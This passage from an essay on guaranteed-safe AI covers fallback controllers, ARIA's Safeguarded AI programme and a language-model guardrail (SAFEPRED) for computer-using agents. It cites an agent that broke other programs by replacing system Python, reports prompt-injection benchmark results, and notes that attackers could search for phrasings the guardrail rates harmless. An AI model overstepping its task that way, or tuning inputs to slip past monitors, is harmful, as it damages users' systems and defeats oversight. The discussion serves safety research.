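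When a system falls back to the cautious controller, drivers will still have the habits they learned during a year with the advanced one. If the cautious controller brakes for everybody, it will reinforce what the aggressive drivers have learned. Tests of the cautious controller from before deployment do not cover these drivers. A fallback can also cause harm if many systems use it at once, as happened when the ten banks all sold to stay within their risk limits. The certificate therefore has to cover the fallback at full scale and with people who have already adapted.

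### Two general replies to sceptics

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reason to prefer a written model to an unwritten one, but the assumptions may still be false. A precise number in a certificate may also lead people to trust a guess about human behaviour more than they otherwise would.

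Their other reply is that an AI dangerous enough to threaten humanity would need to carry out complicated plans reliably. If that is possible, they argue, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But the AI's own understanding of people might not be in a form humans could audit. The argument also applies only to harm that requires skilful planning. Portfolio insurers' sales contributed to the 1987 crash, for example, but the insurers were following a simple selling rule that didn't require anyone to predict the crash.

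### Programmes and guardrails in 2026

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest test of these ideas, Safeguarded AI. The programme began in 2024 and aimed to show that frontier AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

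The programme has since moved £18 million from developing specialised AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, its revised thesis of May 2026. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so there was less reason to pay a team to develop specialised ones. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme will start with cybersecurity and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

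Software is a good place to start because the set of possible behaviours can often be as wide as necessary. A verifier can sometimes prove that a program is safe for every possible input, including any that attackers discover later. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter. Attackers can still get around the proof by stealing a password or tampering with the hardware.

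Ammann's plans for economic and epidemic models are more modest. The thesis suggests that verifiers of such scientific models may have to check for consistency rather than correctness. A consistent epidemic model can still leave out the people who stay at home because they have seen its forecast.

Some guardrails approve actions without any proof. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the world model for an AI agent that operates a computer. In the paper's motivating example, an agent replaces a computer's main version of Python to get one project running, which breaks other programs that depend on the old version. Before each action, the language model predicts the immediate change on the screen and the likely longer-term result, then lists any safety rules the action would break. If the resulting risk score is too high, the agent receives an explanation and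 has to propose another action.

With the guardrail, the agent ended a larger share of its tasks without breaking a rule, whether or not it succeeded at them. On OS-Harm, a set of tests for computer-using agents, the share rose from 87% to 99%. On WASP, where web pages contain planted instructions meant to mislead the agent, it rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. The agent also succeeded at more of its tasks. Rule-following improved less on tasks with long-term risks, because the agent had followed the rules in 93.2% of them even without the guardrail.

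These results are useful evidence about the tested tasks, but they fall far short of a certificate. A language model judged whether the agent had followed the rules. In a separate test on recorded WASP sessions, the guardrail classified 90.6% of individual steps correctly as safe or unsafe. If its errors were independent, it would classify every step of a ten-step task correctly only about 37% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that the guardrail's failures came from limits in its reasoning and in the written safety rules.

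A fixed set of tests also cannot show how attackers would adapt to the guardrail. They could try many phrasings and keep the ones the guardrail predicts to be harmless. To measure this adaptation, researchers could let a team of attackers query the guardrail for several weeks, then rerun the tests with the attacks the team developed.
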